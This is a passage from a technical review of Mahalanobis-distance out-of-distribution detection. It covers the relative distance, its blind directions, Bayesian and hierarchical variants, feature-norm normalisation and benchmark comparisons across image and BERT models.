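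If the Mahalanobis score mostly ignores what the classifier uses, it should complement detectors based on the softmax. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this by adding ODIN's score to the weighted sum. For detectors tuned on SVHN and tested on LSUN, adding it raised the AUROC from 0.688 to 0.846 for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, and from 0.434 to 0.519 for the ResNet. But with a single Gaussian in place of the class means, adding ODIN lowered the ResNet's AUROC from 0.767 to 0.564.

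## The relative Mahalanobis distance

Kamoi and Kobayashi showed that low-variance directions detect house numbers, which look nothing like the CIFAR-10 photographs. On near-OOD inputs, the same directions can add more noise than signal. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, therefore subtract a second distance from the plain class-conditional score:

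relative distance = (min over c of D_c²) - D₀²

D₀² = (f(x) - μ₀)ᵀ Σ̂₀⁻¹ (f(x) - μ₀)

Here μ₀ and Σ̂₀ are the mean and covariance of all n training feature vectors, regardless of class. The Gaussian with this mean and covariance is the background model. An input scores high if it is far from every class but less far from the training data as a whole.

### A likelihood ratio

The score compares two explanations of an input, a class Gaussian with density p_c and the background Gaussian with density p₀. Taking the logarithm of each density, subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

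D_c² - D₀² = -2 ln(p_c/p₀) + ln(|Σ̂₀|/|Σ̂|)

The factors of 2π in the two densities cancel. The determinant term and the factor of 2 are the same for every input and class, so they don't affect the ranking. Ranking inputs by relative distance is therefore the same as ranking them by their largest likelihood ratio, with all classes treated as equally common. The determinant term does shift the zero point, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that the class and the background fit equally well, and the cutoff still has to come from held-out data.

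The ratio also works with other density models. Ren and colleagues replaced both Gaussians with normalising flows, which are neural networks that learn a density. With the flows, dividing by the background density raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 0.761 to 0.783. The Gaussian version reached about 0.81.

### Why the plain distance fails on similar inputs

Ren and colleagues looked for the cause in a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. They split D² into its terms c²/λ, one for each eigenvector of the tied covariance. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, the terms were clearly larger on average for OOD images than for in-distribution images. In the remaining directions the averages were about the same, so those terms mostly added random variation to both groups. Subtracting the background distance nearly eliminated their contribution,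 and the AUROC rose from about 0.75 to 0.81.

Keeping only the high-variance directions gave a similar result. The AUROC peaked at 0.797 with the top 76 directions, but choosing 76 required searching over OOD test results, whereas the relative distance has nothing to tune. Dropping the top directions made detection worse, the opposite of what Kamoi and Kobayashi found for house numbers. The single Gaussian, which had matched the class-conditional distance on house numbers, scored 0.529 here.

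A simulation illustrates the effect. Two classes have 1,024 independent features with standard deviation 0.25, and their means differ only in the first feature, where they are -1 and 1. The OOD inputs have means of -3 and 3 in that feature, eight standard deviations from the nearer class mean. This adds 64 to their squared distance, but the other 1,023 features add random variation with a standard deviation of about 45, so the distances of in-distribution and OOD inputs overlap heavily. Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.831 for the plain distance. The relative distance separated the two groups perfectly, because the class and background Gaussians are nearly identical in the other 1,023 features and their contributions cancel.

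### Results before and after fine-tuning

Ren and colleagues tested both scores on images, DNA and language. The genomics task is to recognise DNA sequences from bacteria outside the ten classes used in training. CLINC is a set of requests to a virtual assistant, grouped by the user's intent, and its OOD requests fit none of the known intents. The table gives AUROCs for networks trained from scratch, pretrained networks used unchanged, and pretrained networks trained further on the in-distribution classes.

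| Features | In-distribution data | OOD data | Plain | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.885 | 0.897 |
| Trained from scratch | ten bacteria | other bacteria | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| Pretrained vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| Pretrained BERT | CLINC intents | other requests | 0.755 | 0.920 |
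| Fine-tuned vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.999 | 0.988 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | CLINC intents | other requests | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | ten bacteria | other bacteria | 0.559 | 0.720 |

The relative distance helped most on pretrained features that hadn't been fine-tuned for the task. After fine-tuning, the plain distance did slightly better on three of the four tasks shown. The gap for CIFAR-10 was only about 0.01, but the share of pairs ranked wrongly went from 0.13% to 1.18%. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes features that don't distinguish the classes, which leaves little noise for the background to cancel.

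Genomics was the exception, and the plain distance was unstable there during training. For the network trained from scratch, the plain distance's AUROC fell from 0.662 after 50,000 steps to 0.531 after 500,000, while classification accuracy on test data rose from 82% to 86%. The relative distance's AUROC rose with accuracy and then levelled off, but on the fine-tuned genomics model it only tied with that of the largest softmax probability, at 0.720.

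Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found a similar pattern across many image models, using ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs as the in-distribution data. The relative distance beat the plain one in most settings, and the margin was largest for models pretrained on other data and not fine-tuned on ImageNet.

### The directions that cancel

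The cancellation that removes noise also removes any sign of novelty in the same directions. Ren and colleagues don't derive this limitation, but it follows from their definitions.

An example's deviation from the overall mean is its deviation from its class mean plus the class mean's deviation from the overall mean. The deviations within each class add up to zero, so the cross terms vanish and the background covariance splits into two parts:

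Σ̂₀ = Σ̂ + B

B = the sum over c of (n_c/n)(μ_c - μ₀)(μ_c - μ₀)ᵀ

The C deviations in B, weighted by class size, also add up to zero. They span at most C - 1 dimensions, so B has rank at most C - 1 and can be written as MMᵀ, where M has at most C - 1 columns. The Woodbury identity, which gives the inverse of a matrix after a low-rank change, then says

Σ̂₀⁻¹ = Σ̂⁻¹ - Σ̂⁻¹M(I + MᵀΣ̂⁻¹M)⁻¹MᵀΣ̂⁻¹

Let z = f(x) - μ₀, m_c = μ_c - μ₀ and y = MᵀΣ̂⁻¹z. Both D_c² and D₀² contain the term zᵀΣ̂⁻¹z, which is the only one that involves all p directions. It cancels, and the rest is

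D_c² - D₀² = yᵀ(I + MᵀΣ̂⁻¹M)⁻¹y - 2m_cᵀΣ̂⁻¹z + m_cᵀΣ̂⁻¹m_c

Since m_c is a combination of the columns of M, the middle term also depends on z only through y. The relative distance therefore depends on at most C - 1 numbers, the discriminant coordinates, however many features the network has.

With one class, B is zero, so the two Gaussians coincide and every input scores 0. With ten classes and 512 features, at least 503 directions have no effect on the score. With CLINC's 150 intents and BERT's 768 features, at least 619 directions have no effect. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and a network with 768 features, there may be no such directions.

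The discriminant coordinates don't all count equally either. After a change of axes that turns Σ̂ into the identity and makes B diagonal, coordinate i contributes

(yᵢ - m_cᵢ)² - yᵢ²/(1 + bᵢ)

where bᵢ is the variance between class means divided by the variance within classes. For an input far out along coordinate i, this is about bᵢ/(1 + bᵢ) times its contribution to the plain distance. If the class means vary a tenth as much as the examples within a class, a large deviation keeps only 9% of its weight.

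The contribution is also lowest beyond the class mean. With two equally common classes and b = 0.1, the lowest score goes to an input about 3.2 standard deviations past its class mean, on the side away from the other class. This input favors the class over the background more than any other input does, even though the class rarely produces it.

### A three-dimensional example

Suppose a room has a light sensor as well as the two thermometers from the first section. The light sensor averages 3 by day and -3 at night, with variance 1 in each class, and the two classes are equally common. By day and by night, the thermometers have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and they are independent of the light sensor. In the background Gaussian, the light reading has variance 1 + 9 = 10 and the thermometers keep their covariance. Their part of the distance cancels, which leaves

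relative distance = (|x₁| - 3)² - x₁²/10

where x₁ is the light reading.

| Light and thermometer readings | D² from nearest class | D₀² | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 2) | 4.2 | 5.1 | -0.9 |
| (3, 2, -2) | 80 | 80.9 | -0.9 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| (8, 0, 0) | 25 | 6.4 | 18.6 |

The 1% cutoffs are about 11.3 for the plain distance and 5.6 for the relative one. Only the relative distance flags (0, 0, 0), where the light level is halfway between day and night. But it gives the reading where the thermometers disagree the same score as an ordinary warm reading, and that score would still be -0.9 if one thermometer read 200 and the other -200.

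Ren and colleagues' simulation put the OOD inputs on the one axis where the classes differed. If it had moved those inputs eight standard deviations along any other feature instead, the plain distance would still have had an AUROC of about 0.83, but the relative distance's AUROC would have fallen to about 0.5.

### How much signal the cancelled directions hold

For OOD images that resemble the known classes, the loss can be small. In one comparison on a CIFAR-10 network with 512 features, the relative distance, which uses at most nine coordinates, averaged an AUROC of 0.898 on near-OOD images and 0.924 on far-OOD images. The plain distance, which uses all 512, averaged 0.854 and 0.902.

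The directions that the relative distance cancels can also help detect OOD inputs. In an experiment on ImageNet, *WDiscOOD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) whitened the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 with the tied covariance and removed the 1,000 directions that best separated the classes. The class means differ along at most 999 directions, so the relative distance ignores all the remaining ones. Using only these remaining directions, the distance from the overall mean gave an average AUROC of 0.866 over six OOD datasets, the same to three decimals as the full Mahalanobis distance. The remaining directions did better than the removed ones on three of the datasets, including one of textures, and worse on the other three. A weighted sum of the distances in the two sets of directions averaged 0.872.

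Low-variance directions can still be relevant to the classes, but the evidence on them is similarly mixed. For one vision transformer without ImageNet fine-tuning, Janiak and colleagues got the lowest FPR95 mainly from the low-variance end of the spectrum. In a pathology test, *MaRS* (2026) measured the ratio of the size of OOD deviations to the normal variance in each direction of its residual features. This ratio was 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in those that explained the first 90% of the variance. Ren and colleagues' interpretation of these directions as common noise fits CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, but it can't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

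The plain distance is the sum of the relative distance and D₀². A designer can therefore use the relative distance and cover its blind directions with a second score that has its own cutoff. If each score has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the total false-alarm rate is at most 1%.

The cancellation is exact only if both covariances are computed with divisor n, or if the same ridge constant is added to both. If the software uses the usual unbiased divisors, n - C for the tied covariance and n - 1 for the background covariance, each direction outside the discriminant coordinates contributes -(C - 1)/(n - C) times its share of the plain distance. This factor is larger in magnitude when there are fewer examples per class. With 150 classes of ten examples, it is -0.11, so the further an input deviates in those directions, the more normal it appears. Shrinking the two matrices with different intensities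 also prevents exact cancellation, and the remaining contribution can be positive or negative.

### The probability of a new class

In *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, Randolph Linderman and colleagues reach almost the same score by asking how probable it is that an input belongs to a class absent from the training data. They use a Dirichlet process mixture model, a clustering model that always leaves some probability for a cluster not yet seen.

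In this model, a known class c has weight n_c p(z|c), its number of examples times its density at the input's features z. A new class has weight αp(z). The constant α controls how readily the model expects new classes, and p(z) is the density averaged over all the classes that the prior allows. The odds that the input belongs to some known class are

(1/α) × the sum over c of n_c p(z|c)/p(z)

Each ratio compares a class with a background, as the relative distance does. For Gaussian classes with a tied covariance and equal numbers of examples, Linderman and colleagues prove that, up to a constant, the log odds differ from -½ times the relative distance by at most ln C plus an error. The ln C comes from summing over all the classes instead of taking the best one, and it matters only when several classes fit almost equally well. The error vanishes as the number of examples per class grows and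 the tied covariance becomes small relative to the background covariance.

That last condition can't hold in every direction when C - 1 is less than p, because the two covariances are equal in directions where the class means don't differ. The match on real data has a simpler explanation. In the model, the covariance of a new class's density is the prior covariance of the class means plus the tied covariance. For the CIFAR datasets, Linderman and colleagues set the prior covariance to B, the covariance of the observed class means. The sum is then Σ̂₀, and the model's average AUROCs were within 0.0001 of those of the relative distance.

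This also explains the blind directions. Using B as the prior covariance assumes that the mean of any new class lies in the space spanned by the known class means. A deviation outside that space is as improbable under a new class as under a known one, so it is not evidence of novelty.

On ImageNet, Linderman and colleagues found that the model did better when the prior covariance was the covariance of all the data. The background covariance is then Σ̂₀ + Σ̂, which is twice the tied covariance in the directions where the two distances used to cancel, so deviations there keep half their weight. In the room example, the thermometers' disagreement would score about 39 instead of -0.9, and the ordinary warm reading about 1.3. ImageNet is a poor test of this advantage because it has 1,000 classes for 768 features, and the AUROCs hardly differed from those of the relative distance.

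### Letting class covariances differ

The tied covariance remains a strong assumption. Linderman and colleagues reduced a vision transformer's features to 128 dimensions and compared the covariance matrices of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The matrices differed more than sampling error would explain. Some classes had larger variances than average in nearly every direction, and others had smaller ones.

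Their hierarchical model gives each class its own covariance but draws all of these from a common prior centred on the tied covariance. The estimate for a class is then, apart from a small term for the mean, a weighted average:

Σ̂_c = [kΣ̂ + n_c S_c] / (k + n_c)

S_c is the class's own covariance, and k is the strength of the prior, measured in examples. This is linear shrinkage with the tied covariance as the target. If k is 30, a class with ten examples gets 75% of its covariance from the tied matrix, and a class with 300 gets 9%. An algorithm chooses k by maximising the probability of the training data from all the classes together. A very large k gives the tied model, and a small one gives nearly separate covariances. The predicted densities are multivariate t distributions rather than Gaussians, which allows for uncertainty about each class's covariance.

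Full covariance matrices for 1,000 classes with 768 features have about 295 million distinct entries in total. Linderman and colleagues therefore also tried a diagonal model, which rotates the features so that the tied covariance is diagonal and then estimates 768 variances per class. A coupled version adds one scale factor per class, so that all of a class's variances can be large or small together. The table gives average AUROCs on OpenOOD, a standard collection of image benchmarks.

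| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 0.854 | 0.902 | 0.589 | 0.693 | 0.790 | 0.926 |
| Relative distance | 0.898 | 0.924 | 0.802 | 0.830 | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| Hierarchical, full | 0.906 | 0.935 | 0.792 | 0.812 | 0.707 | 0.863 |
| Hierarchical, diagonal | 0.891 | 0.909 | 0.792 | 0.829 | 0.806 | 0.909 |
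| Hierarchical, coupled diagonal | 0.883 | 0.907 | 0.781 | 0.793 | 0.810 | 0.907 |

Switching from the plain to the relative distance changed results on CIFAR-100 far more than any hierarchical model did on any dataset. The full model gained about 0.01 on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, but did much worse than the relative distance on ImageNet, which has about 1,300 per class and more features. On ImageNet, the diagonal models gained up to 0.01 on near-OOD images and lost about 0.02 on far-OOD ones. No model was best on all three datasets, and a designer without OOD data would have had no clear way to choose among them.

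Linderman and colleagues say that their models help especially when there are relatively few examples per class. Their direct evidence is a simulation with ten classes in two dimensions. When the class covariances differed strongly and examples were scarce, the hierarchical models clearly beat a relative distance with a separate covariance for each class. This advantage shrank as examples were added. With 20 examples per class, the hierarchical models also beat the ordinary relative distance if the covariances differed enough. But 20 examples in two dimensions are ten per dimension, whereas ten examples with 768 features are about one per 77 dimensions. On ImageNet, where each class had fewer than two examples per dimension, the full model was already overfitting, and its OOD detection stopped improving beyond about 128 dimensions.

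## Feature norms and why results differ between models

The same Mahalanobis detector can work well on one image classifier and badly on another that is just as accurate. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two transformers on ImageNet, SwinV2-B (87.1% accuracy) and ViT-B augreg (84.5%), a vision transformer named for its augmentation and regularisation recipe. The OOD images came from NINCO, a set of photographs that excludes ImageNet's classes. With the plain distance, the FPR95 was 58.2% for SwinV2-B and 31.3% for ViT-B augreg, so the detector missed nearly twice as many OOD images with the more accurate classifier.

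To find out why, Müller and Hein tested whether the features of each class are Gaussian and whether all classes have the same covariance, as the tied Gaussian model assumes.

### Testing the two assumptions

The first test uses the norm of a feature vector, which is its length. For a Gaussian class with mean μ and covariance Σ, the squared norm has

mean = tr(Σ) + ‖μ‖²

variance = 2 tr(Σ²) + 4μᵀΣμ

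With many features, the norm should hardly vary. If each of SwinV2-B's 1,024 features had variance 1 within a class and the class mean had length 32, the norms would average about 45 with a standard deviation of 0.9.

Real features have unequal variances, which weakens this effect, so Müller and Hein also drew artificial features from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B's features. The norms of the artificial features varied little. The norms of the real features had heavy tails and varied far more, both within classes and between class averages.

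QQ plots along single directions also showed heavy tails for SwinV2-B and DeiT3, another transformer. These plots pool the deviations from all the class means, so the heavy tails could come from non-Gaussian classes or from Gaussian classes with different variances. The spread of norms within classes is more direct evidence against Gaussian classes.

For the second assumption, Müller and Hein measured how far each class's variance along a direction differs from the tied variance, as a fraction of the tied variance. They squared this difference and averaged it over all directions and classes. If Σ̂_c is the covariance of class c and

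A = Σ̂^(-1/2) (Σ̂_c - Σ̂) Σ̂^(-1/2)

then the average over directions is [2 tr(A²) + tr(A)²] / [p(p + 2)]. It is zero if the class has exactly the tied covariance.

SwinV2-B scored 0.26, so a class's variance typically differed from the tied variance by about 51% (the square root of 0.26). The augreg network scored 0.05, or about 22%. With roughly 1,300 Gaussian examples per class, sampling error alone would produce a score of only about 0.0015, so both networks violate the assumption that classes share the same covariance, and SwinV2-B violates it much more strongly.

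### Why short feature vectors pass as familiar

In SwinV2-B, D² rises with the feature norm for both in-distribution and OOD images. The detector therefore tends to reject in-distribution images with large feature norms and accept OOD images with small ones.

Müller and Hein tested this by multiplying the feature vectors of the OOD images by a constant and leaving the in-distribution vectors unchanged. The detector detected every OOD image when they doubled the vectors and almost none when they halved them. It detected none even when they multiplied by zero, which made every OOD vector all zeros.

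The detector's geometry explains this result. The squared distance D² of the zero vector from class c is μ_cᵀΣ̂⁻¹μ_c. In 1,024 dimensions, a typical member of a class has a D² of about 1,024 from its own class mean, and a cutoff that accepts 95% of Gaussian points is about 1,100. The detector therefore accepts the zero vector if its D² from at least one class mean is below the cutoff. This is the weakness of one-sided cutoffs in high dimensions described earlier.

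It also explains why Mahalanobis detectors sometimes miss very simple synthetic images, such as a plain black square, a failure that the NINCO paper reported. Such images contain little variation, so they often activate the network weakly and produce short feature vectors. NINCO photographs, by contrast, often have longer feature vectors than ImageNet photographs, so a short vector is not a general sign of an unfamiliar input.

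### Dividing each feature vector by its norm

The remedy in *Mahalanobis++* is to replace every feature vector with

f(x)/‖f(x)‖

before computing the class means, the tied covariance and the distances. All vectors then have length 1, and only their directions differ. The method needs no retraining, no OOD data and no tuning.

In an example with two features and two equally common classes, the feature vectors of class 1 point along the first axis and those of class 2 along the second. In both classes, the angle has a standard deviation of 3 degrees, and the length has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. Each class has a variance of about 4.0 along its own axis and 0.28 across it, but the tied covariance has a variance of 2.1 in both directions. With or without normalisation, a cutoff of about 13 on the squared Mahalanobis distance accepts 99% of ordinary inputs.

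| Input | Length | Angle from class 1 | D², original features | D², normalised features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unfamiliar direction | 8 | 20° | 6.4 | 88 |
| ordinary direction, long | 16 | 0° | 17 | 0.0 |
| ordinary direction, very short | 1 | 0° | 38 | 0.0 |

The first input is almost seven standard deviations from the usual direction of class 1, but the original detector accepts it because the tied covariance overstates how much direction varies. Normalisation corrects this and stops the false alarm on the second input. The class covariances still differ, because each class varies only across its own axis.

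The original detector flags the third input because its norm is 4.5 standard deviations below average. After normalisation, this input is indistinguishable from an ordinary member of class 1. Normalisation similarly hides any other input that is unusual only in its norm. A designer who expects such inputs can check the norm separately, using a cutoff set on held-out data.

### Results on 44 ImageNet models

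Müller and Hein tested the method on 44 publicly available networks and averaged the FPR95 over five OOD datasets.

| Score | Average FPR95, original features | Average FPR95, normalised features |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| Relative distance | 41.8% | 38.9% |

Normalisation improved the plain distance on 41 of the 44 networks and the relative distance on 39. Part of the average gain comes from one network, a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together. Its FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Without this network, the average gain for the plain distance would be about 6.6 percentage points instead of 7.6.

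Most of the five OOD datasets contain some images that really belong to ImageNet classes, and a good detector should accept these. The gains were larger on NINCO, which avoids this problem. The average there fell from 53.8% to 42.9% for the plain distance and from 49.2% to 43.2% for the relative distance.

Normalisation made the synthetic images much easier to detect. Müller and Hein tested 17 kinds and counted a detector as failing on a kind if its FPR95 was at least 10%. With the original features, the plain distance failed on 5 kinds for a ConvNeXtV2 network, 10 for SwinV2 and 14 for a transformer pretrained with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions. After normalisation, it failed on none. Normalisation leaves only the direction of a vector, so the short vectors of these images must also point in unusual directions.

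The table compares the mismatch between class variances with the average FPR95 on the five datasets. Each pair gives the values before and after normalisation.

| Network | Variance mismatch | FPR95, plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 → 0.12 | 41.6% → 26.7% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 → 0.15 | 39.8% → 32.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 → 0.18 | 25.0% → 21.0% |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 0.17 → 0.08 | 43.2% → 28.1% |
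| ViT-B augreg2 | 0.14 → 0.07 | 54.2% → 38.2% |
| ViT-B augreg | 0.05 → 0.05 | 25.7% → 28.3% |

Within a network, a better fit of the Gaussian model mostly goes with better detection, but the relationship is weak between networks. ConvNeXtV2-B has one of the worst fits but detects OOD images about as well as the augreg network, which has the best fit. The model's fit therefore can't fully explain why results differ between networks.

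When the cutoff was set to accept 95% of ImageNet test images, the 5% wrongly rejected using SwinV2-B features came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 after. With 50 test images per class, random rejections would come from about 920 classes. Normalisation spread the false alarms more evenly, but they still fell disproportionately on some classes.

### Networks that normalisation does not help

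The plain distance got worse on three networks: the base and large augreg transformers, both pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, and an ordinary ResNet-50. The large augreg network went from 21.0% to 23.9%, and the ResNet-50 from 49.5% to 52.0%.

The two augreg networks already nearly met the assumptions. Their norms varied little and did not correlate with D², and their features had much lighter tails than the other networks' features. So normalisation had little to correct, and it may have removed some useful information about length, although Müller and Hein did not establish that.

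The augreg2 network in the table isolates the effect of fine-tuning. It started from the same pretrained weights as ViT-B augreg, but its developers fine-tuned it with a different learning rate and different image augmentation. Its accuracy is slightly higher, at 85.1%, but its feature norms vary widely and its FPR95 with the plain distance is more than twice as high. Changes that hardly affect accuracy can therefore make a Mahalanobis detector much worse. Even after normalisation, augreg2 has an FPR95 of 38.2%, compared with 25.7% for the original augreg features.

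Normalisation harmed the relative distance most on ordinary ResNets. On a ResNet-101, it raised the FPR95 of the relative distance from 55.6% to 66.8% but lowered that of the plain distance from 45.9% to 43.5%.

Janiak and colleagues found the same exceptions when they tested the plain distance. Normalisation raised the average FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7% for a base-sized augreg network and from 25.3% to 28.2% for a large one.

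### Predicting performance from the training features

A designer without OOD data can't test each version of the detector and keep the best. Janiak and colleagues therefore looked for properties of the in-distribution features that would predict how well the detector works. Across 21 transformers, the plain distance had an FPR95 between 25.3% and 56.5%, and no version was reliably best. The relative distance raised the FPR95 from 33.8% to 41.4% for DINOv2, a network trained without labels, but cut it from 56.5% to 36.7% for an EVA02 network fine-tuned on a larger version of ImageNet.

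They settled on two properties. The first is the local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data spread out around a typical point. If points fill an m-dimensional region evenly, doubling the radius of a small ball multiplies the number of points inside by 2ᵐ, which is 4 for a plane and 1,024 for ten dimensions. The estimate for a point with distances r₁ to r_k to its k nearest neighbours is

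m = -1 / [average over j of ln(r_j/r_k)]

In high dimensions, the neighbours are all nearly the same distance away, so the logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is large. Janiak and colleagues used 50 neighbours and averaged the estimates over the dataset.

The second property is how quickly the eigenvalues of the tied covariance fall. They sorted the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and fitted a straight line to their logarithms:

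ln λᵢ ≈ a + s·i

The size of the slope, |s|, measures how unequal the variances are. With 768 features, the largest fitted eigenvalue is about 46 times the smallest when |s| is 0.005, and about 2,100 times the smallest when |s| is 0.01.

Networks with a lower product m|s| tended to have a lower FPR95 for the plain distance, the relative distance and the single Gaussian without classes. This correlation alone is modest evidence, because many of the networks are closely related and Janiak and colleagues chose the product after comparing about a dozen statistics, several of them on three different matrices.

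They also used the product to make a choice, which is a better test of whether it predicts anything. They generalised normalisation to

f(x)/‖f(x)‖^β

Dividing each feature vector by its norm raised to the power β leaves it unchanged when β = 0 and gives it length 1 when β = 1. With β = 0.5, vectors of length 4 and 16 become 2 and 4, so some information about length remains. With β = -1, they become 16 and 256. The best exponent varied widely between networks and OOD datasets.

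To choose β without OOD data, they computed m|s| for β from -2 to 2 and took the interior value at which the product differed most from the average of its two endpoint values. This is usually the highest point of the curve and occasionally the lowest. Usually choosing the highest point is hard to reconcile with the comparison between networks, where lower products were better, and they acknowledge that the relation between networks need not hold within a single network.

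| Version of the distance | Original features | Norm 1 | Chosen exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40.4% | 37.6% | 37.2% |
| Relative | 38.3% | 37.5% | 37.3% |

These are average FPR95s over the 21 networks. For the plain distance, the chosen exponent beat both fixed choices on 10 networks, tied with the better one on 4 and did worse than it on 7. The largest gain was on an EVA02 network without fine-tuning, where the FPR95 was 40.6%, against 44.6% for full normalisation. On a large fine-tuned EVA02 network, the rule gave 40.2%, worse than either fixed choice. So the product has some predictive value, but full normalisation already provides most of the benefit. Janiak and colleagues also report no test of the rule on a separate group of networks set aside while they designed it.

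They also propose a mechanism. D² is the squared length of an input's deviation from the mean, multiplied by a stretch factor that depends on how the deviation is spread across the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. They rotated the deviations, spread them more evenly across the eigenvectors, and altered the eigenvalues. Each intervention changed the variability of the stretch factor as predicted.

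These experiments confirm what the algebra implies, but they measured only how much the scores of in-distribution inputs vary. Detection performance, measured by FPR95, also depends on the scores of OOD inputs. Even for the in-distribution variability, a formula fitted separately to each network from m, |s| and the curvature of the spectrum had a median rank correlation of only 0.54 with the true values as β changed. The evidence supports using m|s| as a rough guide to performance, but does not establish whether m|s| affects performance.

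### Adding class distances to the normalised score

*MahaVar* starts from the normalised distance and uses the distances to all the classes, not only the nearest. An ordinary input is close to one class mean and far from the rest, so its distances vary a lot. With ten classes, squared distances of 10 from one class and 100 from each of the others have a variance of 729. If the nearest class is at 60 instead, the variance is only 144. The new score is

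(min over c of D_c²) - α × (variance of D_c² over the classes)

where α is a weight. Like the relative distance, the variance depends only on the coordinates that separate the class means. But *MahaVar* also keeps the full nearest-class distance, so it does not become blind in the other directions.

On ImageNet, averaged over three networks and five OOD datasets, the FPR95 was 62.9% for the plain distance, 47.4% with normalisation, 52.3% with the variance term and 44.7% with both. Normalisation therefore helped more than the variance term. The variance alone was a poor detector, with an AUROC of 0.599.

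The last step, from 47.4% to 44.7%, also relies on OOD data. The researchers chose α separately for each network using validation images from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the five test datasets. The normalised distance has nothing to tune. The FPR95 also fell on iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants and animals, from 22.2% to 16.1%, but it rose slightly on textures. The AUROC gain was about 0.012 on two of the networks and 0.003 on the third, which has 768 features for 1,000 classes and so can't keep all the class means equally far apart.

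### Adjusting the covariance for each input

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, were concerned that outliers in the training data inflate the variance in directions where OOD inputs also lie. They normalise the features and then change the tied covariance for every new input, replacing Σ̂ with

Σ̂ - ggᵀ

where g is the part of the input's feature vector that lies in the low-variance directions. They intend this to reduce the variance in the input's own direction, so that a deviation there counts for more.

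The formula has the opposite effect when g is large. Suppose the variance in some direction is 0.01 and the input's component there is 0.5, while the class mean's is 0. The adjusted variance is 0.01 - 0.25 = -0.24, and the deviation contributes 0.25/(-0.24), or about -1, to D² instead of 25. In general, if r is the input's deviation from a class mean, the adjusted squared distance is

rᵀΣ̂⁻¹r - (rᵀΣ̂⁻¹g)² / (gᵀΣ̂⁻¹g - 1)

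Guo and colleagues report that gᵀΣ̂⁻¹g is far above 1 in practice, and they rely on this to keep the distance positive. The adjustment then lowers every distance. Any improvement must come from giving less weight to deviations in low-variance directions, which may help where those directions are mostly noise.

The results on ImageNet depended heavily on the network. Averaged over six OOD datasets, the FPR95 was as follows.

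| Network | Plain distance | Adjusted covariance |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 51.8% |
| DeiT | 73.9% | 68.3% |
| SwinV2-B | 52.1% | 51.9% |
| ViT | 27.1% | 26.9% |

For the ResNet-50, a Mahalanobis baseline with normalised features already reached 60.4%, so normalisation accounts for much of the gain. Guo and colleagues add the tied covariance as a separate step, so the baseline appears to use the covariance of all the data instead. Their experiments therefore don't show how much the adjustment would improve on *Mahalanobis++*. Some of their OOD datasets also differ from Müller and Hein's, so the two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable.

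### Where other detectors do better

Even the improved Mahalanobis scores perform worse than other methods in some settings. Several of these methods use the classifier's logits. The energy score is based on the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. ASH-S removes small activations and rescales the rest before computing the logits. ViM combines the logits with the length of the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the training data. NECO measures how much of the feature vector lies within those main directions.

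| Study | Network and OOD data | Best Mahalanobis version, FPR95 | Better alternative, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Hein | SwinV2-B, SSB-Hard | 62.0% | energy, 47.8% |
| Müller and Hein | contrastive ResNet-50, five datasets | 44.5% | ASH-S, 40.6% |
| Janiak and colleagues | DINOv2, five datasets | 33.8% | ViM, 28.9% |
| Janiak and colleagues | BEiTv2 fine-tuned on a larger ImageNet, five datasets | 29.8% | largest logit, 25.8% |
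| *MahaVar* | ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, six datasets | 45.6% | energy, 39.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | DeiT, six datasets | 68.3% | NECO, 62.0% |

The energy score's large advantage on SSB-Hard, a near-OOD dataset, is consistent with the earlier finding that logits and low-variance directions carry different information. On CIFAR-10, a nearest-neighbour detector also had a slightly higher AUROC than *MahaVar* (0.918 vs. 0.911).

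Most of these alternatives are no more consistent across networks. ASH-S was among the best methods on the ResNet-50 in the *MahaVar* tests, but its AUROC was 0.232 on a Swin transformer, far worse than chance. In Müller and Hein's tests, the energy score had an FPR95 of 90.9% on a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet, compared with 44.6% for the normalised Mahalanobis distance. The normalised distance was the best method on 30 of their 44 networks, so it is a sensible default for image classifiers when a designer has no OOD data for comparing methods.

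## Detection experiments with few examples per class

An ImageNet detector can estimate its tied covariance from more than a million images, but a chatbot developer may have only five sample requests for each intent, and a factory may have only a few photographs of a new part. Detectors fitted to so little data perform badly. Possible causes include a poor covariance estimate, inaccurate class means, and poor features learned by the network.

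### Changing only the covariance

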